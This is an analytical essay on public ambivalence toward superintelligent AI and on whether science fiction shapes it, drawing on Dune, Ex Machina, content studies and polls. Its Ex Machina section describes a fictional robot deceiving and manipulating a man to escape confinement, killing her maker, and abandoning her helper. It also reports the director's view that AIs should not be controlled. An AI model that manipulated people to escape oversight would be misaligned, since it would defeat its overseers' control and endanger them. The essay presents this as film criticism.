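# Public ambivalence toward superintelligent AI and the influence of science fiction

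## What superintelligence, ambivalence and the influence of a story mean

Public ambivalence toward superintelligent AI is the mixture of hope and fear that many people feel about machines that would far exceed human intelligence. The same person may expect such machines to cure diseases and worry that they will escape human control. Commentators often attribute the fear to science fiction, including films such as *Ex Machina* (2014), novels such as Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), and many stories of rebellious computers and robots. This causal claim is hard to test. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, not superintelligence, and an evenly mixed poll result can occur even if no one in the sample has mixed feelings.

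### Superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A program that beats every chess grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it does only one thing. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve what no individual could, but they are not single intellects, and they do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation. His definition concerns only what a superintelligence can do, and leaves open what it would consist of and whether it would be conscious. Fiction about AI, by contrast, is often about whether the machine feels anything.

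Later users of the word set different thresholds for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses two in the same campaign. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, concerns systems that would outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The accompanying press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks".

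Official American usage has since drifted much further. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) pointed out that the order borrows its definition from an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so it includes a film-recommendation service. Readers of American polls from after that date have to check which meaning the respondents had in mind. Arguments about extinction and loss of control concern the older meaning, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

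Almost nobody can judge superintelligent AI from experience, because it remains hypothetical. Ordinary AI is familiar, and 96% of American adults have heard at least a little about it, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People can base their opinions of nuclear power on real reactors and accidents, but for superintelligence they have to rely on analogies, expert arguments and stories. Pablo (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, called a future with such agents difficult "even to conceive". Novelists and film-makers imagine such a future by giving the machine a voice and a motive and showing what happens next.

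So stories could influence what people think of superintelligence, but people also have other things to reason from. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed World Values Survey data from 24 country samples and found that general optimism about science and technology predicted a favourable view of AI better than anything else they examined. People could easily extend that optimism, or its absence, to superintelligence without being influenced by fiction. There is little direct evidence on this, because few pollsters have asked about superintelligence. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* was, to the institute's knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence.

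### Ambivalence, indifference and polarisation

Ambivalence means that one person holds strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. Indifference means that both evaluations are weak. Polarisation describes a population rather than a person. Some people are for the thing and others are against it, and perhaps none of them is ambivalent.

The usual survey question doesn't distinguish ambivalence from indifference, because it offers a single scale from bad to good with a neutral midpoint. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, illustrated the problem with Hamlet, who both longs for death and dreads it. If he marked the middle of a scale about suicide, his answer would leave out nearly everything of interest in his attitude and would look the same as that of someone who had never thought about the matter.

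Psychologists get around this by splitting the question. In the version that Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, used, respondents consider only their positive beliefs and feelings, ignore the negative ones, and rate how positive their evaluation is. Then they do the reverse. The answers give two numbers, P for the strength of the positive evaluation and N for the strength of the negative one. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed in 1995 to combine them like this:

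ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The score is the average strength of the two evaluations minus the gap between them, so it rises with intensity and falls as one side comes to dominate. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), a person who is very hopeful and very afraid, (4,4), scores 4 − 0 = 4, and a person with no feelings either way, (1,1), scores 1 − 0 = 1. A person who is very hopeful and not at all afraid, (4,1), scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, as does a person who is very afraid and not at all hopeful, (1,4).

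If S is the stronger of the two evaluations and W the weaker, the formula reduces to (3W − S)/2. One more point on the weaker side adds 1.5 to the score, and one more point on the stronger side subtracts 0.5. A keen supporter with a slight worry, (4,2), therefore scores 1, the same as the person who feels nothing. A high score reliably indicates ambivalence, but a score of 1 could mean either indifference or a strong view with a slight reservation, so one has to check P and N to tell which.

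Under this scoring, a science fiction film that adds only fear could raise or lower a viewer's ambivalence score. It could move the enthusiast from (4,1) to (4,4), raising the score from −0.5 to 4, or move an indifferent viewer from (1,1) to (1,4), lowering the score from 1 to −0.5. Fear produces ambivalence only in people who already have hope. Evidence that science fiction frightens people is therefore not enough to show that it makes them ambivalent without an explanation of where the hope comes from.

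Averages are where most of the confusion arises. Here are four imaginary populations, all of which come out exactly balanced between hope and fear:

| Population | Average P | Average N | Average of P − N | Average ambivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ambivalent (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone indifferent (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half enthusiasts (4,1), half opponents (1,4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
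| Half ambivalent (4,4), half indifferent (1,1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

A single good-or-bad question would put all four at the midpoint. Asking about hopes and fears separately helps, but the last two rows still match if the pollster publishes only averages. They differ in whether the same people hold both the hopes and the fears. Researchers therefore have to compute each person's score before taking the average. Putting the published averages for the divided population into the formula gives 2.5, which would make a country of opposed camps look moderately ambivalent.

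The score correlates fairly well with how mixed people say their feelings are, but it leaves much of that conflict unexplained. Riketta asked 100 German students to judge an invented fellow student from four adjectives, some flattering and some not, and then to rate how mixed their feelings were. The formula of Thompson and colleagues correlated at 0.62 with the felt conflict, the highest correlation among six competing formulas. In the 1995 comparison by Thompson and colleagues, as Priester and Petty report it, the correlation was 0.40. Some of the unexplained conflict may come from a lack of information. Priester and Petty note that someone who knows only one good thing about a subject may still feel torn because they suspect there are bad things to learn, though other psychologists would call this uncertainty. Nobody has encountered superintelligence, so a fair share of the mixed feelings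 about it is probably of this sort.

Distinguishing ambivalence from indifference matters in practice. *Exploring users' post-adoption use of generative AI* (2025) surveyed 530 users of generative AI and linked ambivalence to both extended use and avoidance, through trust and fear, which one would not expect of indifferent people. Low political priority is also weak evidence of indifference, because voters can fear something and still vote on other issues, such as rent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, inferred a lack of concern from a poll in which 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI likely and only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

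On polarisation, Flanders and Nungsari grouped respondents by their broader values and found that most of the variation in views of AI lay within the groups, so opinion did not divide neatly by worldview. They measured those views with a single question, whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which cannot show how many people would have liked to answer "both".

### How a story could change an attitude

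Researchers have proposed several routes from fiction to opinion, and each implies something different about where to look for an effect.

Cultivation is a slow form of influence. George Gerbner developed the theory to explain how years of watching television shape people's picture of the world. Programmes repeat certain patterns across different plots. Heavy viewers see these patterns more often than light viewers, gradually come to treat them as information about the world, and adjust their attitudes to match. Someone who has watched dozens of machines turn on their makers may expect the next machine to do the same, without recalling any particular film. If this is right, heavy and light viewers should have different attitudes. Later researchers have argued that time spent on a particular genre matters more than total viewing time. The theory does not settle whether science fiction makes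 people more or less favourable to AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the murderous HAL 9000 of *2001* and Skynet of the *Terminator* films with helpful characters such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. Someone who grew up watching the helpful characters might well view AI more favourably.

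Transportation, a term from the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, means absorption in a story, and it can influence a viewer in a single evening. An absorbed viewer puts so much attention and emotion into following events that little is left for objecting to them. Someone listening to a lecture on why machines might deceive us is likely to think of counterarguments, whereas a viewer caught up in a story of deception wants to know how it ends. Afterwards the viewer may believe what the story implied without ever having considered whether they agreed. On this account, the number of films a person has seen matters less than how deeply one of them absorbed that person.

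A third possibility is that a story affects answers through ease of recall, without any lasting change of mind. Most people answer a pollster from whatever comes to mind first, and an example comes to mind more easily if they have met it often or recently. Someone who thinks of Skynet, the hostile AI in *The Terminator*, will give a more negative answer than if they had thought of a chatbot that helped with a tax form that morning, even if they regard the film as nonsense. Effects of this kind should shift with the wording of the question or the week's news.

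Stories can also supply a frame, a central idea of what an issue is about. Brewer and colleagues focus on two frames common in discussion of new technologies. In the social progress frame, a technology solves problems and improves life. In the Pandora's box frame, it is a danger that escapes control once released, and Frankenstein's monster is the archetype. A frame differs from a stance, since people who agree that AI is a Pandora's box may disagree about whether to ban it, guard it or build it first. The news supplies frames too. In the coverage that Brewer and colleagues examined, from March to October 2020, the social progress frame appeared in 55% of items and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. A person who took hope from the news and fear from films would end up ambivalent even if no single source was. This is a guess, but it would explain the hope, which a purely frightening film cannot.

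The remaining route is through the people who build or fund technology. Some of them grew up reading or watching science fiction, and a story may have given them a goal, a name for a product or a disaster to avoid. Their choices affect which machines exist and how companies describe them, and the public forms its views in response. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work with film-makers, argues that technologies on screen can serve as prototypes, showing large audiences that a device is useful and workable before anyone has made it. The gesture-controlled computers in *Minority Report* (2002) are a standard example. If fiction works mainly through the people who build technology, someone who has never seen a science fiction film could still hold opinions that science fiction helped to form, and a comparison of viewers with non-viewers would miss that influence.

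### What each kind of evidence can show about cause

Textual analysis can establish what stories contain, which matters for cultivation because cultivation requires a repeated pattern. Brewer and colleagues observed that earlier accounts of science fiction as mostly hostile to AI were not based on systematic analysis. But even a good interpretation of *Dune* is not evidence of what its readers took from it.

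Surveys can show that people who watch more science fiction hold different views, but they cannot easily show why, because nobody assigns people their viewing. A liking for technology could lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to be optimistic about AI. Brewer and colleagues improved on a one-off survey by returning to the same respondents and measuring how their support for AI had changed. This rules out differences that were there from the start, but not something else, such as a new job, that changed both viewing and opinion.

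Only experiments deal with that problem directly. When researchers randomly assign who sees the frightening clip, any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the clip. But these experiments are artificial. Researchers typically measure the effect of a few minutes of material soon afterwards, while the popular claim is about decades of exposure. The comparison group has also seen many stories about killer robots, so an experiment may find little effect because everyone was already influenced before it began.

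In political cases, speeches and campaign documents can prove that someone invoked a story, and when, but they seldom show whether the story changed a decision or only helped the speaker present one already made. A record of the person's views before they encountered the story would help, but historians rarely have one.

Interviews and memoirs are the most direct way to study the people who build AI. Engineers can say which novel prompted their career and what ideas it gave them, details that a survey of audiences won't provide. But they may misremember, or may prefer to credit a famous book, and they cannot know what would have happened if they hadn't read it.

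## What Dune, Ex Machina and other AI stories say

### The ban on thinking machines in *Dune*

Frank Herbert's *Dune* is set some ten thousand years after a war against thinking machines, and no robot or computer appears in it. Readers learn about the war, called the Butlerian Jihad, mainly from a conversation near the beginning between Paul Atreides, the fifteen-year-old son of a duke, and Gaius Helen Mohiam, a member of a secretive order of women called the Bene Gesserit. Mohiam has just made Paul keep his hand in a box that caused terrible pain while she held a poisoned needle to his neck. She wanted to know whether he was human, because an animal would have pulled its hand out.

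In Dune, when Paul asks Mohiam why anyone would test whether a person is human, she says that people once turned their thinking over to machines hoping to be freed, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers with a commandment from the Orange Catholic Bible, a scripture that Herbert imagined as a blend of several religions, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." Mohiam would have preferred a ban on machines that "counterfeit a human mind".

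Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, reads the exchange as a warning about evil people who control others with machines, more than about evil machines. This seems right, since the machines in Mohiam's account don't rebel or want anything. Some people stopped thinking for themselves, and the people who had the machines took advantage of it. She doesn't suggest that the machines were cleverer than their owners, so the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Herbert's glossary complicates this reading a little, since it describes the Jihad as a crusade against conscious robots as well as computers.

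Mohiam isn't a neutral witness. Her own order controls people without machines, and has secretly bred them for generations to further its aims. The commandment also doesn't quite fit the danger she describes. It bans thinking machines but not slavery, and the Harkonnens, the great enemies of Paul's family, keep slaves openly.

Herbert also shows what replaced the machines. Noble houses employ mentats, people trained to calculate and reason as computers would. An enemy can steal a mentat, just as he could steal a computer. Baron Harkonnen captures the Atreides family's mentat, Thufir Hawat, and controls him with a lingering poison and regular doses of the antidote. Space travel depends on spice, a drug that lets the Spacing Guild's pilots glimpse the future and choose a safe course. Spice comes only from the planet Arrakis, and heavy users die without it. By the end of the novel, Paul can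 take the imperial throne because he can credibly threaten to destroy the spice supply.

This world is feudal, and its emperor grants whole planets to noble families. Herbert doesn't say that the ban caused this, and the Guild's monopoly on space travel may explain it just as well. Still, people who destroyed the thinking machines to escape enslavement have ended up with hereditary rulers and a dependence on one drug. Mohiam does credit the ban with forcing people to develop their own minds, but those minds turn out to be dangerous too. In the sequel, *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul, who has both mentat and Bene Gesserit training, estimates that the war fought in his name has killed sixty-one billion people.

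Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson later told the story of the Jihad itself in a trilogy that began with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). The enemy is Omnius, a computer mind that rules many planets and enslaves their human inhabitants. A robot called Erasmus experiments on captives, and its murder of a small child sets off the revolt. The danger Frank Herbert described remains in the backstory, where Omnius gained power because human tyrants who had used machines to conquer an empire left too much of the governing to them. But for most of the trilogy the machines are the masters, as in *The Terminator*.

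The two versions support different conclusions. If the danger is Omnius, the goal is to make AI obedient. But a perfectly obedient AI could make things worse if the danger is other people with machines, in which case it matters who owns the machines and what they may do with them. People who now use "Butlerian Jihad" as a slogan in arguments about AI could mean either. Settecase traces the name to Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), which considered the possibility of conscious machines nearly a century before *Dune*.

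### Ava's test and escape in *Ex Machina*

*Ex Machina* also begins with a test. Caleb Smith, a 26-year-old programmer at a search company called Blue Book, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan Bateman. Nathan wants him to interview Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body that shows her machinery.

In the usual version of Alan Turing's test, the machine is hidden and a person tries to tell whether they are talking to a machine or a human. In Ex Machina, Caleb objects that he can see Ava is a robot. Nathan replies that they are well past that stage. He wants to know whether Caleb still feels she is conscious, even knowing she is a robot.

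Late in the film, Nathan admits that he was really testing whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape. He had picked Caleb for his loneliness and decency. To succeed, Ava would need self-awareness, imagination, an understanding of what another person wants, and a willingness to use Caleb. Her apparent affection for him is therefore not evidence that she loves him, since she would behave the same way until the doors opened if she were exploiting him.

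Ava has good reason to want to leave. Nathan plans to erase her memory when he builds the next model. He drinks heavily, watches his guest, Caleb, on hidden cameras and keeps a silent robot, Kyoko, as a servant and for sex. Caleb finds recordings of earlier robots, one of which smashes its arms to pieces against a door. He then hacks the security system. In *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*, Holmes describes Caleb rewriting the code so that the doors will unlock the next time Ava overloads the power supply. Ava gets out, and she and Kyoko kill Nathan. She covers her body with skin from the older robots, leaves Caleb locked in the building, presumably to die, and takes the helicopter that had come for him.

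One can read Ava's abandonment of Caleb in *Ex Machina* as an escape. She is a prisoner who faces something like death, and Caleb arrives as her jailer's guest and employee. He helps her partly because he is attracted to her, and he seems to expect them to leave together. She owes him nothing for that, and if she lets him go, he can tell people what she is. One can also read it as a betrayal. Caleb took a serious risk for her, she encouraged him to take it, and she doesn't appear to hesitate before abandoning him. In *Untold AI*, which compares screen fiction with real proposals about AI, Noessel (2018) treats the film as an illustration of the AI box problem, the question of whether a confined machine could persuade someone to let it out. On that reading, Caleb's fate shows why a machine's indifference to human welfare is frightening.

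### What Garland and his advisers intended

Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*, sides with Ava. In NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he called the film "more in defense of artificial intelligence" and said that its anxiety was about the humans. He told Motherboard that Ava is the protagonist and that he deliberately led viewers to think it was Caleb. Caleb's job is to work out what is going on in Ava's head, but partway through he begins to wonder instead where he stands with her, and a viewer who has taken him for the hero may well do the same. Garland also pointed out that the machines seem to feel for each other, though not for the two men. He connected this to how people can stop feeling empathy when they care about others only in relation to themselves.

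Alex Garland used sound and design to build sympathy for Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*. He told NPR that the audience first sees her as plainly a machine and then gradually loses that sense, even though her machinery stays visible. He gave her sounds a slightly "nursery" quality to suggest innocence and added a pulse that resembles a heartbeat. In Scene Creek's *Interview Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*, he called Nathan a jailer and Caleb the jailer's friend, who may or may not be trustworthy, but he accepted that viewers would bring their own experience and might side with someone other than Ava.

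In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, the interviewer suggested to Alex Garland that *Ex Machina* seems to say people won't be able to control AIs once they create them. Garland answered that people shouldn't try to control them, because a sentient AI would have rights. The interviewer saw a warning about loss of control in a film that Garland, its director, meant as an argument against control. This is only one viewer's reading, but it shows that an author's intention does little to determine a story's effect.

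A writer in the New Statesman complained that Garland has to objectify Ava to criticise men for objectifying her. The camera lingers on her naked body, while the men keep their trousers on. A defender could reply that the audience has to see Ava as Caleb does to make the same mistake. The objection still matters because a viewer who sees Ava mainly as a seductress will probably take the ending as a betrayal rather than sympathise with her.

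The idea for the film came from Garland's argument with a friend who thought that machines could never be sentient. Garland instinctively disagreed and began reading about AI to keep up. The book that helped him most was *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Garland then asked Shanahan to look at the script. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan said that the script was about 95% finished by then and that he corrected only a few small phrases. He also told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that his main influence came before the screenplay. Shanahan wrote a fragment of code that appears on Caleb's screen and prints the catalogue number of his book when run. NeuroBanter's *Ex Machina* (2015) names the geneticist Adam Rutherford as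 another adviser.

At least one scientific correction changed the film. Garland told Scientific American that he wrote the speech about going beyond the Turing test because someone who checked the script pointed out that the test needs blind controls. Shanahan admired the result so much that he named it the "Garland test". He also recognised something of his book in Caleb's behaviour. The book draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people normally treat others as conscious because of how they behave, not because they have deduced it. Caleb likewise starts treating Ava as a person without ever reaching a formal verdict on her.

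It is harder to say whether she is one in the sense that matters for the ending. In an essay that Holmes reprinted, Shanahan argued that the attributes people associate with consciousness occur together in humans, but that an AI might have some without the others. He thought a machine with human-level intelligence would have to be aware of the world but would not obviously have to be capable of suffering. He then asked whether such a machine might suffer if someone thwarted its every goal, and left the question open. Ava in her glass room is close to that case. Empathy is another of the attributes he lists, so a machine could conceivably have enough of a mind to deserve its freedom and still feel nothing for the man it leaves behind.

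A shot that Garland cut from the ending would have pushed viewers toward this less comfortable interpretation. Shanahan told Y Combinator that the script called for an "utterly alien" view, full of waveforms and facial recognition vectors, through Ava's eyes as she speaks to the helicopter pilot. An early edit included a rough version, and he thinks the film-makers dropped it because it didn't work very well. Viewers who cheer for Ava and viewers who feel sorry for Caleb both tend to judge her by human standards, and the shot would have given them more reason to doubt whether those standards apply.

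Garland himself is ambivalent about AI. He told Motherboard that AI "could be dangerous" and is "also terrific", and he compared its potential to destroy mankind to that of the nuclear bomb. He told Scientific American that an AI might do a good job of deciding how the British health service allocates drugs. He compared the big technology companies to NASA in the 1960s, doing work he badly wanted done, but he thought that anything so powerful needs watching.

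Garland also suspected that the AI films of the time had "nothing to do with AIs" and came from anxiety about surveillance. Nathan built Ava's mind from data he collected by spying on Blue Book's users. While Garland was raising money for the film, one person doubted that audiences would believe a phone could gather so much about its owner, but had no trouble with the walking, talking robot. By Garland's account, the film was already in production when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of government surveillance. Nathan is a good example of Mohiam's "other men with machines", and in this respect *Ex Machina* is more like *Dune* than it looks. Someone could have learned to fear a machine uprising from *Ex Machina*, but only by overlooking much of what Garland put into it.

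### Counts across many works

Two stories can't show what science fiction in general contains. The broadest survey of its themes is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Dihal (2019). They examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the themes into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
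| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity in the process |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control determines whether the hope or the fear in each pair comes true. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan has dominance over Ava until she escapes and he faces an uprising. The robots he builds for his own gratification have also left him with hardly any human company. *Dune* fits the pairs less closely. Mohiam's ancestors wanted something like ease, but other people enslaved them, which is the dominance hope as its victims experience it. The table lists dominance as a hope because it is written from the point of view of whoever owns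 the machine.

The scheme is a classification that includes a pair however many works it appears in, so it can't show whether hope or fear predominates in fiction. The sample also mixes stories with non-fiction, which makes it harder to separate novelists' contributions from those of scientists and journalists. Cave and Dihal argue that these imaginings can influence how people develop and regulate AI, which may be true, but a survey of texts can't demonstrate it. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, applied the four pairs to popular films, including *Ex Machina*, and treated the films as cautionary tales. To support the claim that the films influence the public, Baker relies on other scholars' view that it is reasonable to assume that popular culture influences people.

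A narrower study, *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), catalogued 108 distinct robots from 134 films. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most screen robots are rebels.

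The sample weakens this point, however. The team chose films mostly for their current popularity and accepted anything scoring above 5 out of 10 on IMDb, so the films are popular but not necessarily good. About a third came from the five years before the study, fewer than 6% came from before 1980, and nearly all were in English. The loyalty figure covers servants and assistants but not soldiers, the category that includes the killer from *Terminator 2*. The catalogue of robots includes Iron Man and Doctor Octopus, who are humans with mechanical equipment, and the giant machines of *Pacific Rim*, which have human pilots. Some of the labels are also debatable. The team gives Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), as its example of a servant that stays in service until the end of the plot, but she leaves her user at the end of the film.

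Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used a different method and found a more even balance. They searched IMDb for films about robots and AI, found 113, and ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages by the words they share. The largest group, which they called "antagonist", had 27% of the classified text, while "support", in which AI helps people, had 22%. The other groups concern the relationship between people and their creations, missions to save society, systems of rules, and institutions.

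These percentages measure the amount of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The labels also depend heavily on interpretation. Most of the support group comes from *Star Wars*, so its typical words include "ship", "imperial" and "falcon". Much of the antagonist group comes from the *Terminator* films, and its typical words include "door", "truck" and "pistol". The software clearly separated space battles from gunfights, and the researchers interpreted the first group as being about helpful AI and the second as being about hostile AI.

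Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, looked beyond films and English-language works. They worked with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to choose 115 fictional AIs from 1912 to 2019. Of the works these came from, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 were novels. Two experts scored each AI on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and learning ability, and their scores agreed closely. The team then used cluster analysis, which groups similar items, to sort the AIs into four types. The scores run from 0 to 1.

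| Type | Number | Examples | Friendliness | Acts in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000; the combat aircraft Yukikaze | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet; Lacia in *Beatless* | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Machine | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The average friendliness, weighted by the size of each type, is about 0.73, so the AIs are again far from uniformly hostile. The infrastructure type, an AI that runs a network or a facility, is the most recent. It first appears in the sample in 1970, in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, about an intelligence in the telephone system. It is also the closest to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, since it combines the broadest abilities with the highest learning scores.

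The Japanese works differ somewhat from the familiar American ones. HAL 9000 and Yukikaze are both of the buddy type, machines that work alongside a crew or a pilot. HAL kills most of its crew, while Chohei Kanbayashi's *Yukikaze* focuses on how the pilot gradually learns to accept the decisions of an intelligence quite unlike a human one. Satoshi Hase's *Beatless* is set after machines have surpassed people. Lacia looks like a young woman, but she is the public face of a vast system that predicts human behaviour and steers it through people's social responses, including their responses to gender. Readers have to consider who is responsible for a decision that such a system has shaped. Ava manipulates one man to escape a building, whereas Lacia's kind of influence could operate on a whole society.

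These are contrasts between individual books. Osawa and colleagues did not report friendliness separately for Japanese and American works, and Japanese experts chose both sets, so the American works are ones that matter to readers in Japan. Hase, who wrote *Beatless*, also co-wrote the paper, which singles out the novel as a key work for future AI design.

None of the three counts weighted works by how many people had seen or read them, which matters for cultivation, the theory that people absorb patterns they meet again and again. Osawa and colleagues asked for unique characters and, where several were alike, took the original. Saffari and colleagues counted a robot once however many sequels it appeared in. Both rules make sense for a catalogue, but they remove most of the repetition that cultivation is supposed to work through. Peiro and colleagues kept the sequels in, and hostile AI came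 out slightly ahead.

### Whether the stories are ambivalent

A story can give its audience strong reasons for hope, fear, or both. *Ex Machina* gives both. Ava is a marvel whom many viewers want to see free, but she leaves a man to die. *Dune* is more one-sided about thinking machines. Herbert gives hardly any reason to want them back, except that life without them is hard. He presents the ban on them as having both good and bad effects.

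Much of the genre's mixture of hope and fear comes from different stories that are each largely one-sided. The robots of *Star Wars* are mostly loyal companions, while the machines of *The Terminator* mostly want to kill people, although the later *Terminator* films added a protective one. In this respect, the genre resembles a polarised population more than an ambivalent one. A person who has seen both series might still end up ambivalent, so fiction could be a source of both hope and fear.

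Dihal, in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, argues that hopes and fears about AI go together because the hopes require machines with humanlike qualities, and those qualities also give a machine the autonomy to refuse. A companion that can love its owner can also stop, as Samantha does in *Her*. If Dihal is right, writers who take the hope seriously will keep running into the fear, even if they don't mean to frighten people.

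The explanation fits Ava well but fits some other cases less well. The machine type that Osawa and colleagues describe has almost no consciousness or language, and does damage because it is too inflexible to stop. In Mohiam's history of the Jihad, obedient machines would have served the enslavers well.

### What the stories leave out

Noessel tried to measure the gaps systematically by comparing the lessons about AI that films and television series imply with the recommendations in published manifestos on AI, such as Google's AI principles. He found 29 recommendations that no film or series in his survey reflected. He also ranked the works by how well they matched the manifestos, with a heavy penalty for myths and an adjustment for reviews. The television series *Person of Interest* came first, and *Ex Machina* came sixth. Noessel decided which lessons matched which recommendations, so others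 might find somewhat different gaps. He had also helped to write the manifesto with the most matches.

Science fiction rarely shows many copies of an AI working together, although a successful AI program would be easy to copy and a world with one superintelligence could soon have thousands of instances. In Osawa and colleagues' sample, the score for acting in groups averages only about 0.11, and it is practically zero for the human type, the most common one. They suggest that people find it difficult to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. Stories also usually need characters, who tend to be one of a kind. Exceptions include Omnius, which keeps copies of itself on different planets, and Samantha in *Her*, who admits that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them.

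These stories also rarely show gradual change. In *Ex Machina*, Ava is already finished when Caleb meets her, and her predecessors are hanging in cupboards. *Dune* covers in one sentence how people stopped thinking for themselves, though this must have taken generations. Saffari and colleagues noticed that film-makers have little interest in robots of limited intelligence and seldom show the engineering problems that occupy real roboticists. Someone who relied on such films would expect a single moment when a machine becomes aware, and might not recognise a slower transfer of decisions from people to machines as the same kind of event.

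Companies do appear in these stories, often as villains, from the Tyrell Corporation in *Blade Runner* to Blue Book in *Ex Machina*, but the stories don't show how a company works. Garland was interested in firms that talk to their customers like friends while taking their data, but he reduced the whole firm to one man, alone in a house in the wilderness. Nathan has no research team, board, safety department or competitor about to release a rival product, and nobody can argue with him about whether to build Ava. When Smith asked Shanahan what kind of AI film he would suggest, his suggestions included a story about the struggles of the scientists and engineers. He also wanted a positive story, like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans and AIs live together in harmony.

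Governments and laws also get little space. The institution group in Peiro and colleagues' study accounts for 8% of the classified text, the smallest share of the six. It includes Cold War films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *WarGames* (1983), in which officials hand military decisions to a computer. No regulator or police officer appears in *Ex Machina*, and Ava enters a society that doesn't know she exists. *Dune* is unusual because it covers the scripture, schools and monopolies that people built after the war to live without the machines. Herbert left out the machines and the war itself almost entirely.

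## What opinion surveys show about hope and fear

Counts of films and novels find a fairly even split between helpful and hostile AIs, but American opinion of AI is much less balanced. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, and in every one more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. In June, for instance, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

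Results look more lopsided when pollsters offer a middle answer. Pew and Gallup both did, and in each survey only 9% took the positive side. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, respondents chose between more harm and more good in people's day-to-day lives. While 55% chose harm, close to Pew's figure for concern, 34% chose good. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions differ in other ways, but many people who take a middle answer seem to lean toward AI when they have to choose. Strong feelings are mostly negative. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

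Roser left out polls that draw on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Some polls are positive. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters HarrisX interviewed in July had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one. Respondents may have been thinking of the AI products they use rather than AI's effect on the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) shows how this distinction can affect answers. In February, 40% of adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

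### The pace of AI and the threat to survival

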